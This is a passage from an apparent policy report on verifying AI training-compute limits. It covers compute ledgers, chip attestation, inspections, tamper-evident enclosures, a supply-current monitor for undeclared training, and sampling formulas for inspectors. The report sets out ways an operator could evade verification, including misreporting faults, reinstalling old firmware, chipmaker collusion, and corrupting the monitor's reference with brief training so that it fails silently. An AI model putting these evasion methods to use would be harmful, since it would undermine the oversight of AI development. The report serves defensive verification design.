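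The discrepancy that a verifier can tolerate depends on the limit and on how long an operator could spread out the work:

| Limit | Chip-hours needed | Share of two weeks' capacity | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 694,000 | 2.1% | 0.08% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69.4 million | More than the site has | 7.9% |

The last column shows that if the verifier closes the accounts every two weeks and lets 1 percent of the hours go unexplained each time, an operator can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in the third period without ever exceeding the tolerance. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours over from one period to the next.

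Faults are the easiest term to estimate because large computing centres have published data on their failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) reports 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one Meta cluster and 2.3 on another. The 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run equal 3.8 per thousand server-days, if each server held eight chips. For a site with 100,000 chips, these rates imply 29 to 81 failures a day. If each failure puts an eight-chip server out of action for a full day, genuine faults would take up 0.2 to 0.7 percent of capacity.

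This share is small, but it varies enough within a single company to cause a problem for an auditor. If the verifier allows for the higher rate and the operator's servers are as reliable as those in the better cluster, the operator could falsely report about 400 working chips as broken at any given time. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. The verifier should therefore base the allowance on each site's own record, and ask for evidence of individual repairs whenever the same chips keep appearing on the fault list.

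Failures also leave healthy chips idle. When one chip in a synchronised run breaks, thousands of others wait while engineers replace it and reload the last saved weights. Meta reported that the Llama 3 run spent more than 90 percent of its time on effective training, so interruptions took up less than 10 percent. On 16,384 chips over 54 days, 10 percent is about 88,000 chip-days, enough for 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An operator that exaggerated its stoppages could hide more computing in this idle time than in the broken chips themselves. Power readings help detect this, because a waiting chip draws much less power than one that is training.

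### A ledger of declared work

Declared work is usually the largest item in the accounts, and the most detailed recent proposal for recording it is a company ledger in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes slowing AI development by moving companies' chips from research that makes models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers, rather than by limiting training runs. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Nobody could trust a company's claim to have moved its chips without knowing how all its chips were being used, so the proposal needs the same accounts as a chip-log audit.

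The company would begin by logging every job, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Whom the ledger names | What else it records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Answering customers | The customer's access key | Model, tokens, and whether the results feed into training; the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it |
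| Internal use of models | The user's access key | Model, tokens and, on the same condition, the transcript; links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring of models | The job's owner | Model, tokens and, where allowed, the transcript; a link to the work under observation |

The links between entries are the most useful part of the ledger for finding omissions. If an AI agent launched a training job that is not in the ledger, the agent's entry will point to a missing entry, as entry 4 did in the hash chain. To hide the job, the company would also have to alter the records of whatever started it and whatever it started.

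The company would then convert all its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and use both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and admit that the boundary is hard to define. Finally, the company would estimate its idle time, in which they include spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In their example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers, 2 percent to customer work that later feeds into training, 4 percent to screening for misuse, and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle.

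Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as harmless, picked at random, weighted by compute. A third-party auditor would verify the whole disclosure. At first the company could publish it as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but Dean and Larsen want it to move to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reporting. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully, though this would not stop executives determined to lie, or a group of employees deceiving the company's leaders.

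In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must confirm both that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company is not using any others. The ledger is much better for the first task than the second. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, and a company that rents chips under another name would leave those chips out of the ledger.

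According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. The cloud company's bills are a second record of the same chip-hours, kept by a business with its own reasons to count them correctly. An auditor entitled to see both the bills and the AI company's records can look for hours that appear in only one. This check can help catch honest mistakes and cheating by one company acting alone, but it would not work against a government that can give orders to both companies.

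Chips logged as idle need a separate test because "idle" is the only entry with no code, customer or transcript to check. If 7% of 100,000 H100s are logged as idle, those 7,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four days of secret training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) proposes measuring the current supplied to a chip, from outside the chip, to tell whether it is training when its operator has declared it idle. The verifier could also send supposedly idle chips data to store and hash. One of Monfared and colleagues' tests uses hashing speed to tell whether data is in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower. If the verifier sent enough data to fill the fast memory, a chip secretly holding a model there would have to remove the model or put some of the data in slower memory and respond late.

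Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error in the finished accounts to about 6 percent, even under that pressure. The figure is best read as a design target, since nobody has tried this at a real company. Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, say that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

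If the error in accounting for compute were 6 percent, a company that had promised to cut capabilities research from 64 percent of its compute to 20 percent could not hide a failure to do so. Whether that error is small enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP on training runs depends on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a single run hidden within the error would reach about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is still under the limit. At a site as large as the biggest of May 2026, with the computing power of 760,000 H100s, a hidden run would reach the limit in about nine weeks. The error would be too large to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP at either site, since a hidden run could reach that size in five days even at the smaller one.

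## Checking that reports are not forged

An operator can account for every chip and every hour and still hand over false reports. Signatures rule out only some kinds of forgery. A valid signature proves that whoever signed the report held the chip's secret key, and that nobody has changed the report since. It does not prove:

- that the readings are true, because a chip with altered firmware can sign an invented snapshot hash as validly as a real one
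- that the chip signed the report, because anyone who has copied the key out of the chip can make the same signature elsewhere
- that the report is recent, because an operator could save one from an idle day and send it again
- that the chip is where the operator says it is, a gap in Nvidia's system that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out

Attestation narrows the first three gaps. The chip signs a statement about which firmware it is running. A verifier who knows that this firmware logs correctly then has a reason to believe the log.

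### How a chip attests to its firmware

Nvidia publishes few details of how its chips do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together for the H100 from patents, open-source code and their own experiments:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the key.
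2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter begins a chain of checks. Each piece of firmware has to carry a valid signature before it can run.
3. The chip hashes its firmware and mixes the result with the built-in secret to make a second key, which signs its reports. Different firmware would produce a different key.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge, and the chip includes it in the reply. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a match between the two numbers among the results of a check, so an old reply would fail.
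5. The chip's signed reply contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or settings.
6. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine. It asks Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of approved values. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

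Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their equipment did not support attestation for several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system using Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in which the verifier checks the host processor and GPUs together and the links between GPUs are encrypted. This system still covers only one server, not a training run on thousands of servers. In April 2026, Ansari rated attestation of AI workloads for governance as needing more research and development.

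The more basic limit for an auditor is that a chip can pass the check while training any model its owner likes. Nvidia says the check proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. Passing would help an audit only if the approved firmware kept a log, and no chipmaker offers firmware that logs weight snapshots.

### Old firmware and late updates

If Nvidia released logging firmware, earlier versions would still carry valid Nvidia signatures, so an operator could reinstall one that keeps no log. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in the chip's protected memory. The chip blocks any firmware older than that version, and each important update permanently raises the minimum.

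An operator could also put off the update until just before an inspection. Shavit would therefore have chips attest well in advance that they have installed it. Even then, a chip that attests on Monday might run something else on Tuesday. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the firmware stayed in place:

- an update that permanently removes the option to switch off signature checks
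- a counter in the hardware that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware
- challenges at random times, with very little time to reply
- electricity meters or other sensors outside the chip

Random challenges would be hard to evade during a large run. If each of 100,000 chips received one challenge a day, the operator would have to give valid replies to about 29,000 challenges during a seven-hour run. But a site with no outside connection could receive them only if the verifier had a device inside the building.

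Firmware also takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might report the hash of the harmless version. Baker and colleagues suggest that examiners may have to open some chips and directly read the memory that holds the first start-up program.

### When the chipmaker helps the operator

Attestation depends on the chipmaker at almost every step. The chipmaker creates the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the approved hashes and runs the service that checks them. Intel's own service for checking servers passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and returns no result if Nvidia's service is down.

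If the chipmaker and operator collude, a chip that produces false logs can pass every check. The chipmaker could sign firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off and publish that firmware's hash as an approved value. It could also keep copies of the chips' secret keys and use them to sign reports that misstate what the chips are doing. A Chinese verifier in an American datacenter would have to trust an American company to vouch for the chips, and an American verifier would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

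Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and operator could work out the approved hashes together by simulating the start-up of a compliant chip. They would also need a way to revoke the chipmaker's signing keys. Under the same proposal, the chipmaker would disclose the design of at least the security parts, and examiners would take a random sample of chips apart and scan each layer with an electron microscope to check that it matches the design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but examiners could save time by scanning different layers from different copies, or only the part of the chip that handles security. These measures are expensive, destroy the sampled chips and expose trade secrets.

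Even an honest chipmaker can make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the security technology built into Intel and AMD processors. Software updates can fix many such flaws, but usually not those in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Physical access is an even harder problem. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's system is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that systems of this kind protect against hostile software, so users have to trust the datacenter's operator to keep the hardware safe, but in an audit the operator is the suspect. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that someone with physical access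 can forge attestation evidence on current commercial server hardware.

Petrie and Aarne think attestation may still be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. A state has the money, laboratories and secrecy to make that effort. A signature is useful against a state only if something physical backs it up, such as guards on the building, inspections of the chips, or measurements from equipment that the verifier controls.

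### Inspecting a chip

The verifier first picks chips at random from the registry. Shavit describes two places to inspect them. Inspectors can go to the datacenter, which saves effort if several of the chips are there. Or the operator can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. This keeps foreign inspectors out of the datacenter, but they can't see how the chip was connected. Someone could also replace parts on the way, so the server would need seals or an escort.

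Wherever they meet, the inspectors go through three checks.

Inspectors first read the serial number, which is often burned into the chip and readable electronically and by eye. If it matches, they probably have the chip they asked for, and the operator has not secretly sold it. A counterfeit could carry a copied number, so it would be sensible to make the chip answer an attestation challenge as well.

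Next, inspectors read the log in the chip's permanent memory and compare it with the operator's reports. A hash on the chip that is missing from the reports shows that the operator withheld a report. If a hash is in the reports but not on the chip, the operator may have invented the report, or the memory may be faulty. The comparison can't reveal anything the chip never recorded. For example, it can't distinguish a chip with logging disabled from one that happened to take no snapshot that month, because both logs are empty.

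Finally, inspectors look for tampering, especially with the mechanism that makes the chip refuse unsigned firmware. Shavit relies heavily on this check because most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide. An operator who disables the log on 1,000 chips this way replaces the evidence in the logs with physical evidence of tampering. But inspectors may miss a very careful attack, and they will almost certainly miss a flaw built in at the factory, since every chip they compare will have it too. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who created such a flaw without adding a component or changing the layout. It was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

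| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A substituted or resold chip | A counterfeit with a copied number; unregistered chips |
| Stored log against reported log | Withheld or invented reports | Anything the chip did not log |
| Signs of tampering | Damage from an attack on the chip | Attacks that leave no trace; flaws from the factory |

Inspectors also need to arrive soon after the operator learns which chips the verifier has chosen. If the operator learns on Monday and they arrive on Friday, it has four days to repair or replace the chips. The operator can reasonably worry that inspectors might steal secrets or plant something. Baker and colleagues would have the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times, a practice used in nuclear arms control for decades.

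### Seals and enclosures

Checking a chip for tampering works better if someone has prepared the chip beforehand to show signs of it. The simplest preparations are seals and cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use and most datacenters already have to some extent. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they argue that an operator would have to defeat the seals on a large share of its chips without being detected once.

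A stronger option is to build evidence of tampering into the walls of an enclosure. Engineers can embed a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties vary slightly from copy to copy in a way that nobody can reproduce (a physically unclonable function). The device measures the mesh and derives its secret key from the result. Cutting through the wall changes the mesh, so the device can no longer derive the key it needs to sign reports. Other enclosures have sensors that erase the keys or permanently disable the chip when they detect an intrusion. An audit does not need to go that far, since its purpose is only to detect cheating.

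Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American security rating for tamper-responsive enclosures, all of which protect small cryptographic processors. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and openings for the air or liquid that cools it can also let tools in. An enclosure around a whole server or rack would be easier to design, but technicians would have to open it whenever something inside broke. A site with 100,000 chips can expect dozens of such failures a day, and someone could tamper with the hardware during any of the repairs.

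Petrie and Aarne also admit that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they don't know how much this would cost per device. Verifiers need this figure most, because an operator would have to break into hundreds of chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A method that costs $1 million per chip is much less worrying than one that costs $1,000.

### Measuring the chip from outside

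A verifier can also check a report against a measurement the chip does not control, such as the electric current supplied to it. If a log shows that a chip was idle on Tuesday afternoon, the current should look like that of an idle chip. Tom Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026).

Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The recordings cover 62 runs and 23.4 hours. The declared activity was reading users' prompts, generating answers, or sitting idle. The prohibited activity was training, sometimes undisguised and sometimes hidden in one of five ways: alternating it with the declared activity, running it alongside the declared activity, varying the timing of the training steps, padding the steps, or lowering the chip's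 power limit.

Most earlier detectors learn from examples of training. This one learned only from declared work:

1. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers. They capture the rhythm of the current but not its overall size.
2. A standard algorithm, an isolation forest, learned what windows of declared work look like. It gives every new window a score for how unusual it is.
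3. A second set of recordings of declared work fixed the threshold for suspicion, at the score that only 5 percent of those windows exceeded.
4. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

Kimpson calls the two sets of recordings together the reference. With a complete reference, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows, including those from all five disguises, none of which it had seen before. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

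On a separate test day, the monitor analyzed a recording in which 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with declared work. Kimpson counts all 188 as found, including 47 that began while an alarm was already on. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be well above or below this, since the test included less than half an hour of generating answers. A verifier looking for a large run could probably ignore isolated alarms, because training that reaches 10^24 FLOP in a month would keep triggering alarms on hundreds of chips for weeks.

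### Loud and silent failures

The reference is the weak point because the verifier records it on the operator's own chip while the operator controls what the chip is doing. Kimpson corrupted the reference in several ways and found that the monitor could fail either obviously or without any sign.

A monitor that raises constant alarms is useless, but the failure is easy to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Anyone could tell that something was wrong and record the reference again.

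A monitor can fail silently, raising no alarms even during hidden training. One such failure arose from what could easily be an honest mistake. The algorithm had learned only from reference recordings of the chip generating answers, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. Idle windows scored as very unusual, so the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. Training scores about 0.7 with a complete reference, and it also scored below the new threshold with the faulty one, so the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. During declared work, it raised as few alarms as a working monitor would.

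An operator could cause the same failure on purpose by training while the verifier records the reference. A small amount of training is enough if it enters the recordings that set the threshold. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of windows exceed, so once training makes up 5 percent of the windows, the threshold falls among the training scores. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 340 windows of declared work reduced detection of one hidden run from 100 percent to zero. Training can also enter the recordings the algorithm learns from, and the algorithm then treats it as normal. When ordinary training made up 7 percent of those recordings, the monitor completely missed another run of the same kind.

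Kimpson's remedy is to run some training deliberately and check that the alarm goes off, a test called a positive control. The working monitor flagged 100 percent of the control windows, while the one with the mistaken threshold flagged 0.17 percent. A single test would therefore have exposed the mistake.

A monitor can pass such a test and still miss disguised training. With those 90 seconds of training in the reference, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training but missed the hidden run entirely. Training that runs alongside declared work scores only slightly above the threshold, so a small rise in the threshold hides it, while undisguised training scores high enough to be flagged anyway. The test therefore shows only whether the monitor can detect hidden work similar to the training used in the test. The verifier would also have to test with disguised training,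 and could include only the disguises it has thought of.

The better protection is to ensure the reference is clean, by having inspectors present during the recording and preventing any training in that time. Kimpson compares this to the inspection of nuclear warheads, where inspectors may check each weapon against a known example and the difficulty is proving that the example is genuine. The reference would also need recordings from several days, because one made from about four minutes of a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

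An alarm shows only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran programs unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training program that discarded every update and so never trained a model. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

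The result is promising, but the experiment used only one chip, and every AI job used a model with 168 million weights, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and nobody has tested whether one sensor could cover several of them. A commercial datacenter serves many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include every kind of work. The sensor also did not measure the current that reaches the chip through its slot in the server.

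The more serious limitation is that Kimpson chose the five disguises in advance and did not adjust them to evade the monitor. A state would adjust its disguises after seeing what the monitor caught. The experiment also left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors. It assumed that the operator could not tamper with the sensor, so the guards and seals that protect the chip would have to protect the sensor as well.

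### The dispute over a chip both sides can trust

Most of these precautions would be simpler if rival governments could trust the same recording device. Naci Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should largely stop trying to build such a device.

To trust a chip, a government has to be sure that it contains no hidden flaw, and some flaws are nearly invisible. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Even a trustworthy processor would need other chips around it. A network tap, for example, needs a complex signal processor just to turn pulses of light into data.

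Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computer to a sealed room at the datacenter. The room would hold at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and glass splitters would send them identical data. Each computer would check the same sample of the operator's records, and a result would leave the room only if all of them agreed. The only parts both sides would have to trust are the splitters and other simple components without programmable logic.

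Checking records can mean repeating large computations, and the fast chips needed for that are the hardest to trust. Cankaya proposes giving a fast chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts then compares the chip's result with that answer. A corrupted fast chip could still return a wrong result, but it would lack the information needed to match a false claim.

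Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about shared hardware. They agree that nobody can fully check an AI chip, so they would put the monitoring in a separate guarantee processor. Anyone could compare its published design with scans of randomly chosen copies. Some of the monitoring could run on chips whose circuits are set after manufacture. These chips have a regular structure that makes additions easier to spot, and their owners can rearrange the circuits so that a flaw planted at the factory may no longer be where an attacker could use it. Each server could also have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that act by majority vote.

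Baker and colleagues see an advantage in security features inside the AI chip because these can access the code and data directly, whereas every outside method has to infer what the chip is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. But they consider the security problems of on-chip features severe and unsolved, and they also propose separate devices that can be built for security instead of speed.

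The two camps agree on more than Cankaya's advice suggests. Both want several processors from different sources to check one another, and both need physical protection around the processors. They differ on what happens when the processors disagree. With a majority vote, an attacker who has corrupted two of three processors can approve a forbidden run. If all three must agree, a single honest processor can block a false result, but a dishonest one can block every true result and leak information through deliberate faults, at one bit per fault. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

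For rival states, requiring all the processors to agree seems safer, because a blocked result at least shows that something is wrong. But agreement guarantees only that the processors analysed their data correctly, and taps around a group of chips do not capture traffic between chips within the group. A verifier enforcing a limit on training would still want a recorder close to the chips.

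## Deciding how many chips to inspect

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, checking all of the world's 20.2 million AI chips once a year would take about 20,000 inspectors. The verifier therefore has to inspect a random sample, and Shavit gives a formula for how large it must be.

### From one draw to a formula

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly carries out a 30-day training run that uses 10^26 FLOP more than the rules allow. An inspector who then picks one of the operator's chips at random can detect the run from that chip only if it took part in the run and holds a snapshot.

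An H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs at least 38,580 chips, or 38.6 percent of the operator's stock. With one snapshot every ten days on average, each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of holding a snapshot from the run. A randomly drawn chip therefore has a 36.7 percent chance of revealing the run and a 63.3 percent chance of missing it. The chance that every draw misses is 10.2 percent with five draws and 6.5 percent with six, so a verifier who wants a 90 percent chance of detection needs six draws.

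In general, the chance that one draw exposes the run is

q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)),

and s draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^s. The verifier wants that to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives s ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). A run that lasts several inspection periods faces T/Tm rounds of sampling, so each round can be smaller by that factor:

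s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T.

The symbols are:

- s, the number of chips to inspect in each period
- p, the chance of detection that the verifier wants
- H, the limit in FLOP
- a, the FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- T, the number of days the operator spends on the incriminating part of the run
- C, the number of chips the operator owns
- f, the average number of snapshots per chip per day
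- Tm, the inspection period in days

The formula assumes the operator gets full speed from every chip. This favours the operator, because a less efficient run needs more chips and is easier to catch. At 40 percent utilisation, the run in the example would occupy 96,450 of the 100,000 chips, and a single inspection would expose it 92 percent of the time.

### Runs between H and 2H

In the formula, H is the computing that the operator does after passing the limit, because snapshots from before that point prove nothing. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H. Extending it to every run of 10^26 FLOP requires using 5 × 10^25 in place of H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections when the run uses a small share of the chips.

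Shavit thinks that missing a smaller violation may not matter much, because a model's error falls at best logarithmically as training compute grows. A sample large enough to catch a run of 2H with 90 percent probability also has a substantial chance of catching smaller violations. If the operator works at the same pace but stops at 1.5H, the incriminating part of the run lasts 15 days instead of 30, and the verifier still catches the run about 85 percent of the time. If the operator stops at 1.1H, the incriminating part lasts three days and the chance of detection is about 47 percent, which is a large risk to take for 10 percent more training than H.

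### Checking the published table

Shavit calculates the yearly number of inspections for several past and projected language models, assuming H100s, 30-day training runs, 30-day inspection periods, 0.1 snapshots a day and p = 0.9. The table compares some of the published figures with the formula's results. PaLM is a Google model from 2022, and the last two rows are projections.

| Model | Training FLOP | 1,000 chips, published | 1,000 chips, exact | 100,000 chips, published | 100,000 chips, exact |
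|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 229 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 132 | 118 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 10 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | No answer | 771 | 758 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | – | 60 | 45 |

The published figures match an approximation that replaces −ln(1 − q) with q, which is accurate when q is small. For GPT-3 on 1,000 chips, q is 11.5 percent and the approximation gives 6 percent more inspections than needed. For PaLM it gives three times as many as needed. The exact figure for PaLM is 10 a year, but that is less than one a month, so in practice the verifier would inspect 12 chips a year.

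The exact formula gives no value to compare with the 7 for Chinchilla-280B. A 30-day run of that size needs 3,819 chips, but the operator has only 1,000, so the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number.

None of this harms the design, because the approximation always overestimates how many chips to inspect. The overestimate is also the better number to use against an operator who spreads a run over many months.

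### Inspections for today's chips

The next table applies the exact formula to current stocks, with the same settings and the monthly sample rounded up to whole chips.

| Chips to sample from | Limit of 10^26 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with 100,000 | 73 a year (6 a month) | 750 | 7,600 |
| Chinese owners, 1.12 million | 850 | 8,600 | 86,000 |
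| World, 20.2 million | 15,400 | 154,000 | 1.5 million |

An operator with 100,000 H100s is no longer especially large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. Enforcing a 10^26 limit on an operator of OpenAI's 2025 size would take 106 inspections a month.

A compute limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many inspections, and so does a stock of chips with ten times the computing power. At MIRI's proposed monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a month-long run fits on four H100s. The formula then gives about 12 million draws a month from the world's chips. This figure is slightly too high because the formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, but without repeats they would still need to inspect about 9 million chips.

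Faster chips, like a lower limit, increase the number of chips the verifier has to inspect. If the operator with 100,000 H100s replaced them with the same number of Rubins and trained in 8-bit, the run would need only about 2,200 chips, and the verifier would have to inspect 109 a month instead of 6.

The world total of 20.2 million is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's computing power at around 5 million H100-equivalents, "roughly 25% of the world's total", which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

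If inspectors drew every chip with equal probability, an operator could make a run harder to find by using its fastest chips, because the run would need fewer of them. The verifier can prevent this by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. The chance of drawing a chip from the run then equals the run's share of the world's computing power, whatever mixture of chips the operator uses, so the estimate of 15,400 inspections still holds. That estimate assumes 16-bit training. A run that used 8-bit numbers throughout would need half as many chips, so the verifier would need about 31,000 inspections.

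The totals also pose a political problem for a treaty between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. To enforce a 10^26 limit, Chinese inspectors would have to examine about 10,800 of those American companies' chips a year, while American inspectors would examine 850 Chinese ones. The United States would have to accept about 13 times as many inspections as China for both sides to get the same assurance.

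### Choosing p

The 90 percent target is close to existing practice. The IAEA aims for 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive nuclear material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Raising p requires a fairly modest increase in inspections. For the world's chips and a limit of 10^26, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 20,000 inspections a year, and a 99 percent chance takes about 31,000, twice as many as a 90 percent chance does.

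In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) argues that the target probability of detection should depend on how much the operator stands to gain from a prohibited run. A 90 percent chance of detection deters a rational operator only if the gain is no more than nine times the penalty, whereas 95 percent works up to 19 times and 99 percent up to 99 times. The number of chips that must be sampled to deter an operator therefore rises much more slowly than the operator's potential gain. Estimating how much a rival government thinks a secret model is worth is harder.

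### How many inspectors

If each inspector checks 1,000 chips, the worldwide sample would take 16 inspectors for a limit of 10^26, about 154 for 10^25, and about 1,540 for 10^24. Shavit estimated that a 10^25 limit would need 232 inspectors, assuming a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That stock would have about one and a half times the computing power of today's.

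The IAEA has over 275 inspectors, supported by a safeguards department of almost 850 people. An organisation of that size could handle the inspections for a 10^25 limit, as Shavit predicted, but a 10^24 limit would need more than five times as many inspectors.

These staffing figures depend heavily on the assumption that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA carried out 3,136 in-field verifications in 2023, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a similar total for 2025, nearly 3,000 in 191 states. The 2023 verifications took 14,302 days in the field, which is about 11 visits and 52 days per inspector. A chip inspector who spent 52 days a year in the field would have to check about 19 chips a day to reach 1,000.

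Under a 10^26 limit, a site would rarely have 19 sampled chips to check. The monthly sample is 1,268 chips worldwide, so a site with 100,000 chips would have about six of them, and a site with 10,000 would have fewer than one on average. If all the world's chips were in sites of 100,000, inspectors would make about 2,450 visits a year. If they were in sites of 10,000, inspectors would make about 11,500, almost four times as many as the IAEA makes. At one day per visit and 52 field days a year per inspector, that would take 47 inspectors for the larger sites or about 220 for the smaller ones, instead of the 16 needed if every visit covered 19 chips.

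Sending the sampled servers to a central place, as Shavit suggests, would bring the figure back down but require secure transport for more than a thousand servers a month. The job is possible even without centralizing inspections. Parshall notes that the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, alone carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The burden on operators becomes noticeable only at low limits. With a limit of 10^24, inspectors would remove a server from an operator with 100,000 chips about 21 times a day, on top of the 29 to 81 failures a day that a site of that size can expect. Each removal could interrupt a synchronised run.

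### Using fewer chips for longer

An operator might try to evade the sample by training on fewer chips over a longer period. If it uses a tenth of the chips, each draw is a tenth as likely to find one of them, but the run lasts ten times as long and so goes through ten times as many rounds of sampling.

These two effects almost cancel. In the example with 100,000 chips, six inspections a month catch the 30-day run 94 percent of the time. If the operator instead uses 3,858 chips for 300 days, the inspections catch the run 89 percent of the time, and stretching it further makes almost no difference. Shavit finds that even a run 100 times as long reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

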